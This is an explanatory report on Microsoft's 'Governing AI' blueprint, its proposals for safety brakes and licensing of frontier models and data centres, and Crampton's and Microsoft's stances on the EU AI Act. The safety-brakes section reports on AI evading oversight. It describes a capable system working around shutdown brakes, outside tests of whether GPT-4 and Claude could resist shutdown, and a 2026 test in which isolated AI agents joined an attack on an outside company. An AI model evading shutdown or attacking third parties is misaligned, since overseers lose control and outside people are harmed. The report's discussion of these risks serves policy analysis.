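# Natasha Crampton on AI regulation: Microsoft's "Governing AI" blueprint, licensing and the EU AI Act

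## Crampton's role and the five points of the 2023 blueprint

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, heads the office that manages the company's internal rules for building AI, and she often speaks publicly for Microsoft on AI law. In May 2023, Microsoft published "Governing AI," a plan for how governments should regulate the technology. Its five points were to build on existing government safety frameworks, require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, fit the law to the way engineers build AI systems, open AI to public scrutiny and academic research, and form partnerships between governments and companies.

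Governments were looking for a way to start regulating AI. The White House had just asked leading AI companies for safety commitments. A week before the paper came out, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had urged the US Congress to license the most powerful models. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and built its supercomputer, endorsed licensing, and critics later questioned its motives.

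### Crampton's career and office

Crampton is a New Zealand lawyer, originally from Auckland according to RNZ's *Calling Home*. She worked at the law firm Simpson Grierson and became in-house counsel for Microsoft in Australia and New Zealand in 2011, according to LawFuel's trade-press profile *The Visionary New Zealand Lawyer Leading Microsoft's Ethical AI Revolution*. She had specialised in copyright, privacy and internet safety. According to a UN Global Compact speaker biography, she spent seven years in the two subsidiaries, helping customers in highly regulated industries move to the cloud, and then became lead counsel to the Aether Committee, Microsoft's advisory committee on responsible AI. The biography also lists her as a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, where she served in a personal capacity.

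According to the ChIPs Network, Crampton has led the Office of Responsible AI since 2019, the year Microsoft set it up. The *Responsible AI* page on Microsoft's policy blog shows that she still had the title Chief Responsible AI Officer when she signed a post on 1 September 2026.

The office looks after the Responsible AI Standard, a rulebook for Microsoft's engineers, and reviews what the company calls sensitive uses. These are projects that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Crampton also works on public policy. In an early 2023 interview, Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, she said one of her tasks was to track all regulatory developments in AI and help the company develop positions.

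### Who wrote the blueprint

Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* is dated 25 May 2023. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, signs the foreword, and his is the only name on the contents page. Part 1, which contains the regulatory proposals, and Part 2, which describes the internal programme that Crampton's office runs, have no bylines. The 42-page document never names Crampton, although Part 2 quotes five other members of staff on their work in responsible AI.

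Antony Cook, a deputy general counsel at Microsoft, called the paper "Brad Smith's May 2023 report" in Technology Record's *Issue 30* (2023). None of the posts that Microsoft lists under Crampton's name presents the blueprint. One from 1 May 2023 concerns the responsible AI programme, and one from 27 October concerns the company's AI commitments.

She may still have helped with the drafting, given her job. The one piece of textual evidence is a question-and-answer with Crampton in a later British edition, Microsoft's *Governing AI: A blueprint for the UK*. Several of her answers match Part 2 of the original almost word for word, including the account of how the Standard came about and why sensitive uses need separate review. Either her office supplied the text of Part 2 or someone reused company prose for the interview. Either way, the overlap covers only the internal programme, so it gives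 no ground for attributing the regulatory proposals in Part 1 to her. The British edition's chapter on AI governance again carries Smith's name.

### Foundation models and the three layers

The proposals assume a particular way of building and selling AI, in which many different products can draw on the same foundation model. A foundation model is a large model, trained on massive amounts of data, that can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers previously trained a separate, smaller model on labelled examples for each task, such as translating between two languages. A foundation model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can summarise a speech, write code or answer questions without being trained from scratch for each task.

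Microsoft described a "technology stack" with five levels and picked out three of them as the places where law could do most good.

| Layer | What it contains | The case of GPT-4 | Law proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Software that puts a model's output to work | ChatGPT, Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot | Mostly existing law |
| Models | The trained foundation model | GPT-4, which OpenAI developed in San Francisco | New rules and licences, for the most capable models only |
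| Data centre infrastructure | The computers that train and run the model | A Microsoft supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced chips | Licences for operators that host those models |

The reason for dividing the law this way is that different organisations may control the different layers, and each can answer only for what it controls. OpenAI cannot see how a particular bank uses GPT-4 to judge its customers, and the bank cannot test whether the model could help someone attack a computer network.

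### Government safety frameworks

The first of the five points builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed in January 2023 to help organisations govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. Microsoft promised to apply the framework to all its AI services. It also promised that, before it released a high-risk system, qualified experts from outside the product team would attack the system to find failures, a practice known as red teaming.

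The blueprint proposed using government purchasing to get other companies to follow the framework. An executive order would require federal agencies to buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from vendors that attest that they follow it. The term covers systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. A new programme office at NIST could set the minimum requirements, and other agencies would write standard contract language and train purchasing staff.

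Self-attestation means that the vendor vouches for its own compliance. The US government already used it for cybersecurity, and it is quick and cheap to introduce. But Microsoft proposed no outside audit of vendors' statements and did not discuss penalties for false ones, so the strength of the scheme would depend heavily on how strict NIST made the requirements. The scheme would also bind only companies that sell to the government. In his launch speech for *Governing AI*, which he released as a podcast, Smith argued that the rule would still send a signal to the wider market.

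### Safety brakes

A safety brake is a built-in way to disengage or shut down an AI system that controls critical infrastructure. Microsoft took the idea from older machines, especially the elevator. People distrusted elevators until 1854, when Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own elevator in front of a crowd and a brake caught the car.

Only some systems would need one. As a starting point for discussion, Microsoft suggested those that:

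- make choices, or act, in ways that affect a large network;
- take in signals from the physical world or control things in it;
- run wholly or partly by themselves; and
- could well do serious and widespread damage to people, the economy or the environment.

The wording suggests that a system must meet all four. An electricity company, for example, might use AI in two places. One system balances the grid by reading sensors across the network and ordering power stations and batteries to produce more or less as demand shifts, usually without a person approving each order. It acts on a large network, deals in physical quantities, runs largely by itself, and could black out a region with a bad series of orders. The other system answers customers' questions about their bills. It may also run without supervision, and its mistakes may annoy people or cost them money, but it moves nothing physical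 and cannot bring down the network. Microsoft gave customer service agents as an example of low-risk AI inside a critical sector. The test therefore depends on what a system controls, and being used in a sector such as energy is not enough to meet it.

Governments would then take four steps. First, they would define the class of covered systems, which in the United States would build on the 16 critical infrastructure sectors identified by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Second, they would require brakes by design, meaning that a covered system would have to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people would have to be able to disengage it if it misbehaved. The paper is inconsistent about who bears this duty, since Smith's foreword assigns it to the systems' operators and Part 1 to their developers. Third, governments would require operators to test and monitor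 the system where they use it, because a model that is safe in one product may not be safe in another.

The last step would allow these systems to run only in licensed data centres, so that there is a second point at which people can intervene. In the example, the electricity company's control room would have the first brake. If that failed, the data centre's operator could slow the system down or switch it off. An electricity company could build its own data centre and apply for a licence, so it would not have to use one owned by a cloud company such as Microsoft.

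The proposal is clearer about who should control the safety brakes than about what should happen after they are used. A power grid still needs balancing when the AI is off, so shutting the AI down safely requires another controller, human or automatic, that can take over within seconds. Microsoft left such matters to the established discipline of system safety. It also said it should be "provable" that humans can remain in control at all times, which is a very high standard, but did not explain what would count as proof.

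A sufficiently capable system might also learn to predict its operators and work around the brakes. Microsoft raised this objection itself and answered it with test results. Experts from the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and had concluded that neither was capable enough. That was a reasonable answer for the models of early 2023, but the objection concerned future models, for which Microsoft could offer only continued testing and the licensing of frontier models. The reassurance is now out of date. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on an outside company during a test.

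Crampton's closest known statement to this proposal comes from an interview that GZERO Media's *Scared of rogue AI* summarises. She said her team focuses on keeping humans in the decision-making loop, ready to step in if the technology starts behaving in unintended ways. This is the general principle behind a safety brake, but it does not commit her to a legal duty or to licensed data centres.

### Existing law for applications

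The third point assigns legal duties layer by layer, and at the top layer Microsoft wanted few new laws. Its main example was mortgage lending. US law already forbids banks to discriminate by race or gender in deciding who gets a loan. That prohibition still applies if a bank hands part of the decision to an AI system, and the bank cannot defend itself in court by blaming the system, so a second ban on the same conduct would achieve little.

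The same model can be harmless in one application and harmful in another, and often only the organisation that builds or uses the application can test for the harm. For example, a bank can compare its approval rates across groups of applicants, but the developer of the underlying model usually doesn't have that data.

Existing law is hard to enforce against AI systems. A rejected applicant may be unaware that one played a part, and a court may not know how to examine it. Even though this part of the plan relies on existing law, it needs considerable new public spending. Microsoft accepted that regulators would need money and specialist staff, giving as examples the Food and Drug Administration for clinical trials and the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft design, and it offered to support training for judges, lawyers and legislators.

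New law would come in at the two lower layers, where a new agency would license highly capable models and the data centres that host them. Linking the layers is a rule that Microsoft borrowed from banking. To prevent money laundering, banks must "know your customer": they verify identities, draw up risk profiles and watch transactions for suspicious activity. Microsoft's extension, KY3C, has three parts:

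- **Know your cloud.** The developer of a powerful model must know which data centres train and run it.
- **Know your customer.** For sensitive uses, whichever company deals directly with the customer must know who is using the model. This could be the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator.
- **Know your content.** The public should be able to tell, from a label or other mark, when AI has produced a video or audio file or altered an original.

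The second part was the least developed. Microsoft conceded that it had not yet worked out who should collect and keep the customer data in each situation.

### Transparency, research access and partnerships

Under the fourth point, Microsoft promised to publish an annual report on how it governs its AI. It still does so, and Crampton signs the foreword to the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). In the 2023 paper, Microsoft also supported a national registry of high-risk AI systems, written in language that non-specialists can follow, and cited Amsterdam's public register of algorithms as a model. Microsoft accepted that transparency and security would sometimes conflict. For example, many experts believe that model weights, the numerical values that encode what a model has learned, must stay secret for security reasons.

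Universities could not afford the computing power to study large models, so Microsoft backed the proposed National AI Research Resource, a publicly funded pool of computing and data, and suggested opening it to academics in allied countries. Microsoft also said it would let more outside researchers use its own models and OpenAI's through its cloud service.

The fifth point, on partnerships between governments, companies and non-profit organisations, is the loosest, since it sets out aims but proposes no new legal duties. As precedents, Microsoft cited the technology industry's support for Ukraine and the Christchurch Call, an agreement against the online spread of terrorist violence that followed the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. The most concrete measure was a tool to mark AI-generated images and video with data about their origin.

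### Crampton on regulation in 2023

Crampton's own remarks from that year are consistent with the blueprint but much less specific. The fullest come from a World Economic Forum podcast, which *'Self-restraint and regulation'* (Pomeroy and Torkington, 2023) reported in June. She argued that responsible companies should restrain themselves and that governments must also legislate. She said it would be welcome if every company chose the most responsible practices, but "that is not a realistic assumption", so the law should guarantee everyone a baseline of protection. She also expected this to build trust in the technology. Smith's paper, a few weeks earlier, had likewise warned against relying on developers' self-restraint.

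The British Q&A adds little on this subject. Crampton warned that some people would use AI to spread false information, undermine democracy and commit crimes, and said that those who develop and deploy it therefore have a responsibility. The interviewer asked her why responsible AI matters, how Microsoft approaches it and how the Responsible AI Standard helps its teams, but not what the law should be.

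Thousands of engineers and business leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful models. Crampton told the podcast that she understood their concerns but thought a pause would be counterproductive, partly because it would also halt research into the models' safety. She preferred "a plan of action", in which companies would share the practices that already work for identifying, measuring and mitigating risks, and would put forward ideas for new laws, norms and standards. Those are the practices her own office applies inside Microsoft. In the remarks that Pomeroy and Torkington quote, she mentions no licence, new agency or threshold for deciding which models to regulate.

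## How licensing of highly capable models would work

The blueprint would require two licences, one to develop or deploy a highly capable model and one to operate the data centre that runs it. Sam Altman had wanted an agency that could grant a licence and "take that license away", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Microsoft's proposals were detailed, but the company described them as early ideas and left many questions open.

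An imaginary start-up, Larkfield, shows how the scheme would work and where it is incomplete. Larkfield plans to train a language model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then sell access to the model.

### The regulator and the threshold

Microsoft did not say how quickly the new regulator would have to decide, what penalties it could impose or whether Larkfield could appeal. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that an AI "super-regulator" could overlap or conflict with agencies that already have powers over AI. Microsoft's plan would limit this by leaving applications to existing regulators, but some overlap would remain, for example if a hospital wanted to use Larkfield's model in a medical device.

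Larkfield would then have to check whether its model is above the regulatory threshold. Microsoft suggested starting with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate in advance. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Larkfield would need roughly 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft proposed no figure for the threshold, but California's SB 1047 set one at 10²⁶ operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls SB 1047 the most prominent US bill of this type. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, but its threshold would have covered Larkfield's model.

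Microsoft considered compute a workable but imperfect proxy for capability, and one unlikely to last, because better algorithms or new designs would produce more capable models with the same compute. In the long run, it preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which would cover models that are highly capable in areas that matter for safety and security, or that represent breakthroughs people need to understand before going further. Since nobody yet knew how to define such a threshold, Microsoft proposed starting with compute and replacing it "in short order".

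Replacing the compute threshold completely would be difficult. Larkfield can calculate its compute before training starts, but it cannot measure what a model can do until the model is at least partly trained. A regulator that wants advance notice of training would still need compute, or a forecast of the model's abilities, to decide who must give notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the rules.

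### From the training run to the market

As a covered developer, Larkfield would first have to notify the regulator of its large training run. Microsoft did not specify how far in advance it would have to do this, or whether the regulator could refuse to allow the run. The blueprint's text refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" a model, which suggests that Larkfield might need permission to start training. But one of its charts shows a developer meeting safety requirements before release and then getting a licence to deploy the model for permitted uses. In that case, Larkfield could spend its whole training budget before learning whether it may deploy the model.

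*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of US litigation risks, concludes that the government would have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. Once they have one, constitutional due process limits how the government can take it away.

The next requirement is a risk assessment that looks for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities. Larkfield might ask whether its model could help an amateur make a pathogen or break into computer networks on its own. Microsoft (2023) published voluntary commitments that July, promising to write a safety plan for each of its own highly capable models before training began, but it did not propose the same deadline for other licensees.

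Experts from inside and outside the company would also test the model extensively at several points before release. Larkfield could test it when half-trained, when fully trained, and again after adding safeguards. The blueprint does not specify who would choose the outside experts, how much access they would get, or what result would stop the project.

This part of the scheme most resembles the approval of new drugs, but *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that the resemblance goes far. One is that the product is hard to define. A drug company tests a fixed compound, whereas Larkfield's model would change during training and again when customers connected it to other software. Another is that nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms the tests are supposed to rule out.

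If the model passed, the conditions of release would depend on the remaining risk and on how well users, regulators and others could manage it. If the tests showed that Larkfield's model was unusually good at finding software flaws, it might go first to security companies, which could fix the flaws, and to the public some months later. Microsoft did not say whether Larkfield or the regulator would make that decision.

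After release, Larkfield would monitor whether the safeguards worked and whether the model stayed under human control, and would share important findings with the regulator. It's unclear whether a substantial update would count as a new model and require Larkfield to repeat the licensing process. The blueprint has no rule for a developer that publishes its model's weights and can then neither monitor nor recall the copies. Microsoft did observe that moving weights between countries was "trivial", and concluded that licensing would need international cooperation.

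### The data centre licence

The scheme described so far works only if Larkfield reports itself. Microsoft therefore proposed licensing data centres as well, because even a company that ignores the regulator needs an enormous number of chips to train a frontier model.

To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards of cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. Once licensed, it would have to protect the models from theft and attack, share threat intelligence with the developer and the regulator, and help enforce export controls as they changed. It would also have to check customers' identities for some sensitive uses and provide a second safety brake for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Larkfield could choose among licensed operators or seek its own licence.

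Suppose Larkfield rented the chips without getting a model licence. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training run would occupy 50,000 of them for about ten weeks, which no operator could miss. Microsoft suggested, as "one possible approach", that operators report any use of compute that looks like a large training run so that the regulator could investigate.

"Governing AI" sets no threshold for reporting and does not address what would happen if Larkfield divided the work among several operators or went to a country without licensing. It is also inconsistent about which data centres need a licence. One passage names those used for testing or deployment, which would leave out training, while others include development.

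### How long a threshold could hold

About two weeks after the blueprint came out, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay titled *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and that this would get harder every year as training became cheaper. They cited a 44-fold fall in the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard between 2012 and 2019. They also cited Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, whose developers had used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the lowest rental price in the essay, $1.44 an hour, that comes to roughly $800,000.

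Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that it might be more feasible to license only the most powerful models. But they thought enforcement would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer cooperated, and that licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most. They also argued that licensing could make AI less safe. If thousands of applications relied on a few approved models, a single security flaw could affect all of them.

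Microsoft had partial replies to these points. Falcon was well behind GPT-4, and the blueprint would not have covered models of its class. The data centre licence was meant for developers who would ignore the model licence. Microsoft expected a compute threshold to go out of date, so it wanted to replace it.

How quickly it goes out of date therefore matters. If a model costs $100 million to train and training costs fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year, as they did for image classifiers, training an equally capable model would cost $1 million after eight or nine years. Costs may be falling faster for language models.

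Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small model o3-mini matched the company's full-size o1 at mathematics and coding just a few months after o1 came out. A smaller model usually takes less compute to train, but one example is not enough to work out a yearly rate. If training costs fell fourfold a year, they would drop from $100 million to $1 million in a little over three years, so "a few years" would be about right.

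In time, a fixed compute threshold would therefore miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. A threshold based on capabilities would bring those models back under the rules, but the regulator might then have to license hundreds of developers, many of them small and some abroad, and the blueprint has no plan for that. Licensing seems more useful as an early warning. If dangerous abilities appear first in a few licensed companies, which must tell the regulator about them, governments gain some time to prepare before the abilities spread. That would be worth having, but it falls well short of Microsoft's stated aim of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands.

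### Regulating developers instead of models

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose dropping the model threshold and regulating large AI companies as a whole. They object to a compute threshold because costs are falling, and also because a model can be highly capable without reaching it. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to the time it spent reasoning before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

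Compute is also harder to count than it sounds. Developers use models to generate training data, and they often have to restart failed training runs from an earlier point, so regulators would have to decide whether to count the extra operations. Larkfield is above 10²⁶ either way, but a developer whose basic estimate fell slightly short of that figure could need a licence if they were counted.

As one example of an alternative, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can understand a budget more easily than a training method. The rules could also cover risks that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or someone stealing an important algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules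 should be, but list possibilities ranging from disclosure to operating licences like those of nuclear power plants.

A company might try to stay under the spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to deal with this, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such attempts would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good solution to the problem that dangerous capabilities could spread to smaller developers. If Larkfield spent $300 million a year, their example threshold would exclude it, however dangerous its model.

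Microsoft's scheme would at least cover Larkfield, as long as the threshold held. The two approaches also overlap, because the data centre licence already regulates a company and its practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a combination in which training one model above 10²⁶ operations would bring the whole company under the rules. This could be added to the blueprint with few changes, although someone would still have to count the operations used in training.

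### Microsoft's support in 2023

Microsoft repeated its support for licensing twice that year. The eighth of its 14 voluntary commitments, dated 19 July, was to support a licensing regime for highly capable models. The details largely repeat the blueprint, but some are firmer. Microsoft had said in May that it "envisioned" requirements such as advance notice and risk assessment, and it now said that developers "should be required" to meet them. It also no longer insisted on starting with compute. It said the threshold should use compute or capabilities, and that one based on capabilities would probably last longer.

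In September, Brad Smith testified to a Senate subcommittee about a framework for AI legislation proposed by two of its members, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The framework included licensing by an independent oversight body. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, said Microsoft supported this approach. He also proposed that a system judged safe in one country should qualify as safe in another, as aircraft do.

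Smith's wording was softer than in July. He said a licensing regime "may require" notice of training runs, risk assessments and checkpoints, and that Congress should think carefully about the effect on open-source models. The softer wording seems to reflect caution about the details of a real bill, since he did not qualify his support for licensing itself. Crampton signed neither document, so they show only Smith's position and the company's.

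### Crampton's letter of March 2024

Crampton signed a letter to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked how the government should treat foundation models whose weights anyone can download. In the letter, dated 27 March, Microsoft (2024) recommended voluntary frameworks for releasing such models responsibly until international standards were ready. Developers would assess the marginal risk of a release, meaning the danger it adds to what people can do with existing tools. Microsoft wrote that directly regulating open-source development would be "difficult and likely to hamper open research and innovation". It preferred bans on harmful uses, rules for high-risk ones, and government purchasing requirements.

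The letter treats licensing as an exception. It argues that publishing weights mainly makes misuse more likely, but that some misuse would be so destructive that what the government should do hardly depends on how many people have access. Its example is a highly capable model that generates chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content in a way that threatens safety and security. Certain capabilities of this kind "could trigger" licensing of the model or of the environment running it, or restrictions such as export controls. The relevant agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear risks, would define those capabilities.

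The letter mostly applies the 2023 position to a different question. The NTIA had asked about open weights, which the blueprint barely considered, and most open models would have fallen below the blueprint's threshold anyway. The letter's reference to licensing both the model and its environment matches the two licences proposed in 2023, and Microsoft had already wanted to move eventually to a trigger based on capabilities.

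If Larkfield, a frontier developer, published its model's weights, the blueprint would require a licence because the model was highly capable. Under the letter, Larkfield might need one only if the model had a particular dangerous capability, which existing agencies would define. The letter does not mention a new regulator.

It also partly supports the critics of licensing. It notes that small models, including Microsoft's own Phi-2, were outperforming much larger ones and that training was becoming much cheaper, which weakens the case for a compute threshold. It also quotes a different essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, which argues that safety depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

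The letter gives Microsoft's position, but Crampton signed it, so it is better evidence of her own position than the blueprint is. It shows that she was willing to endorse licensing as a possible response to extreme dangers, but not that she supported a licence for every frontier model.

### Statements in 2025 and 2026

No later statement has been found in which Crampton or Microsoft endorses licensing or withdraws support for it, though one could easily exist among the company's many policy papers and speeches. When Crampton spoke to Euronews in July 2026, she mainly discussed data centres, the digital divide and national control over AI, according to the summary of *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* (2026).

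Smith has continued to ask for binding rules. In July 2026, after sudden export-control measures against Anthropic and OpenAI, he complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*). In October he told the BBC that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). Mills (2026), in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*, lists three demands: mandatory reports when AI causes harm, emergency brakes, and government-led independent evaluation before a product reaches the market. The third could amount to a licence if a government could block a product that failed, but if it only published the results, the developer would still decide whether to sell.

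Microsoft also signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The Call's text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), was signed by heads of government and chief executives and commits them to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

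Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained the Call is too weak. The main thing it lacks, compared with the blueprint, is a requirement to get permission. Under the Call, Larkfield would have to explain what its model can do and be able to switch it off, but it could train and release the model without asking anyone, unless national law said otherwise.

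## Crampton and Microsoft on the EU AI Act and its code of practice

In February 2020, about three years before the blueprint, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a white paper on regulating AI. Soon afterwards, at an event in Microsoft's Brussels innovation centre, Crampton said the company welcomed the proposals, Information Age reported. She wanted the scope of the planned law to depend on how severe the potential harm was. She also favoured an incremental approach that focused on higher-risk applications, because some of the questions were hard.

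Crampton said Microsoft identified high-risk uses through impact assessments, which consider who would benefit from a technology and who might suffer. Her examples included a system that misidentifies a loan applicant, who then cannot get the loan, and city-wide surveillance in a country with a poor human rights record. She also thought developers could build some protection into a product, for example by preventing it from capturing images in poor light.

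All of this concerned particular uses of AI, not general-purpose models, which later became one of the most disputed subjects in the law.

### How the Act works

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. It divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine prohibited practices. According to the Commission's *AI Act*, these include social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people's credit, are legal but must meet detailed requirements. Systems at the third level have transparency duties. For example, people using a chatbot must be told that they are talking to a machine. Most other AI systems have no new duties.

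The duties also depend on a company's role. If a software company sells a bank a system for scoring loan applicants, the software company is the provider. It must manage the system's risks, test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The bank is the deployer and must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its performance.

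The Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in a separate chapter, which applies regardless of how people use them. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

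The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training compute is above 10²⁵ operations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law with this year's changes marked. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary start-up, trained a smaller model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, it would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The model would cross the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, although its abilities might hardly change at that point.

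The total also includes operations used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before release. If Larkfield kept to 15 trillion tokens but used another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for these steps, its total would reach 1.05 × 10²⁵ and still exceed the threshold.

A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. The Commission can also change the threshold. These powers address part of the problem Microsoft saw in relying on compute, since regulators can cover a small but very capable model without waiting for a new law.

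Larkfield's full-size model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would be at twelve times the threshold. Larkfield would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross it, and carry out the extra duties. But it would not need a licence and could release the model without waiting for approval, which is the main difference from the scheme Microsoft proposed in 2023.

### What Microsoft asked for between 2021 and 2023

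Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021) summarises the company's comments on the Commission's proposal. Microsoft supported the overall direction but thought many requirements were too prescriptive, and asked for rules based on outcomes and processes. Its main concern was who should bear which duties.

The post describes a restaurant that uses a text analytics service to find favourable customer reviews. The restaurant could also use it to search job applications for key words, which might affect applicants' fundamental rights. Since the supplier often can't see what its customers are doing, Microsoft wanted the law to recognise a "deployer" and to make those closest to the affected people accountable. It also wanted those closest to a system's use to be responsible for monitoring it after sale.

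The blueprint later used the same reasoning to divide duties among its three layers. But the restaurant probably can't tell whether the service misreads certain kinds of application, and a supplier of AI has an obvious interest in moving liability to its customers. Microsoft accepted that suppliers should still test their systems, be transparent about them and have governance procedures. The final Act replaced the 2021 proposal's term "user" with "deployer", though this doesn't establish that Microsoft's submission caused the change.

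By 2022, the EU's member governments were discussing special rules for general-purpose AI. Microsoft opposed such rules in an open letter to the Czech government, which was chairing the governments' negotiations. According to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the company argued that the law could do without separate provisions for such systems. This was consistent with its 2021 view that risk depends on how AI is used.

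In June 2023, a European edition of the blueprint said that the law should impose obligations on powerful models themselves, at least on "a defined class of highly capable foundation models". This was very different from Microsoft's earlier position, though it didn't flatly contradict it. The company could have opposed rules for all general-purpose AI and still supported rules for a few frontier models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, which may explain the change.

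### The European edition of the blueprint

The new edition formed a chapter of a Microsoft report on AI in Europe, and Brad Smith presented its ideas in Brussels on 29 June 2023. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, which Crampton did not sign, Smith kept the five points but changed some of their recommendations.

The most important change concerns licensing. The original blueprint called for "new regulations and licensing" for highly capable models, whereas the corresponding passage in the European edition mentions only new regulations. Licensing appears later, as part of a voluntary code that the G7 countries would agree on and then incorporate into their national systems. Countries would choose whether to join, but a developer in a country that adopted the code could still face a compulsory licence.

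Smith gave no reason for the change. Timing is a likelier explanation than waning enthusiasm for licensing, since he supported licensing in the US Senate less than three months later. The European Parliament had just voted on its version of the Act, final negotiations were under way, and asking for a licensing system would have meant reopening the structure of the law. The G7 did publish a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October, but it does not include licensing.

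Smith kept one licensing proposal in the European text, which was that AI that controls critical infrastructure should run only in licensed data centres. He acknowledged that the Act did not expressly require companies to know their customers, but argued that Microsoft's KY3C approach would help meet the Act's aims.

The European edition was stricter on government purchasing than the original, which relied on self-attestation. Smith suggested that EU authorities buying high-risk AI could require suppliers to prove through third-party audits that they met international standards. He did not say who would approve the auditors or pay them.

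### Crampton's post of January 2025

Crampton's fullest known statement on the Act is *Innovating in line with the European Union’s AI Act*, a post dated 15 January 2025 that Microsoft lists under her name. Much of it explains how Microsoft prepared for the Act's prohibitions, which were due to take effect on 2 February.

First, the company reviewed the systems it already had on the market. Staff sent engineering teams a survey with questions meant to reveal whether a system might involve a prohibited practice. Experts read the answers and followed up with the teams when something was unclear or needed further work. The questions stayed in the company's responsible AI software, so teams building new systems would have to answer them too.

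A survey of this kind should easily catch a product designed to recognise employees' emotions, but it is less likely to catch a general-purpose model that a customer later uses to do the same, because the engineers may not know about the customer. Crampton did not say how many systems the survey flagged, or whether Microsoft changed or withdrew any of them.

The other measures partly fill this gap. Microsoft added new restricted uses to its internal policy to keep its own staff from designing or deploying systems for prohibited purposes. Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act* adds that employees must consult the policy before developing or deploying an AI system. The company was also preparing guidance to stop its marketing and sales staff from promoting general-purpose products for prohibited uses. It changed its contracts as well. For example, its code of conduct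 for generative AI customers now expressly forbids social scoring.

Crampton wrote that Microsoft embraced "shared responsibility" with its customers. Under the Act, a company that supplies a component must support a customer who builds it into a high-risk system. Microsoft offered versions of the testing tools it uses itself and documentation, including 33 "Transparency Notes" on what its services can and cannot do.

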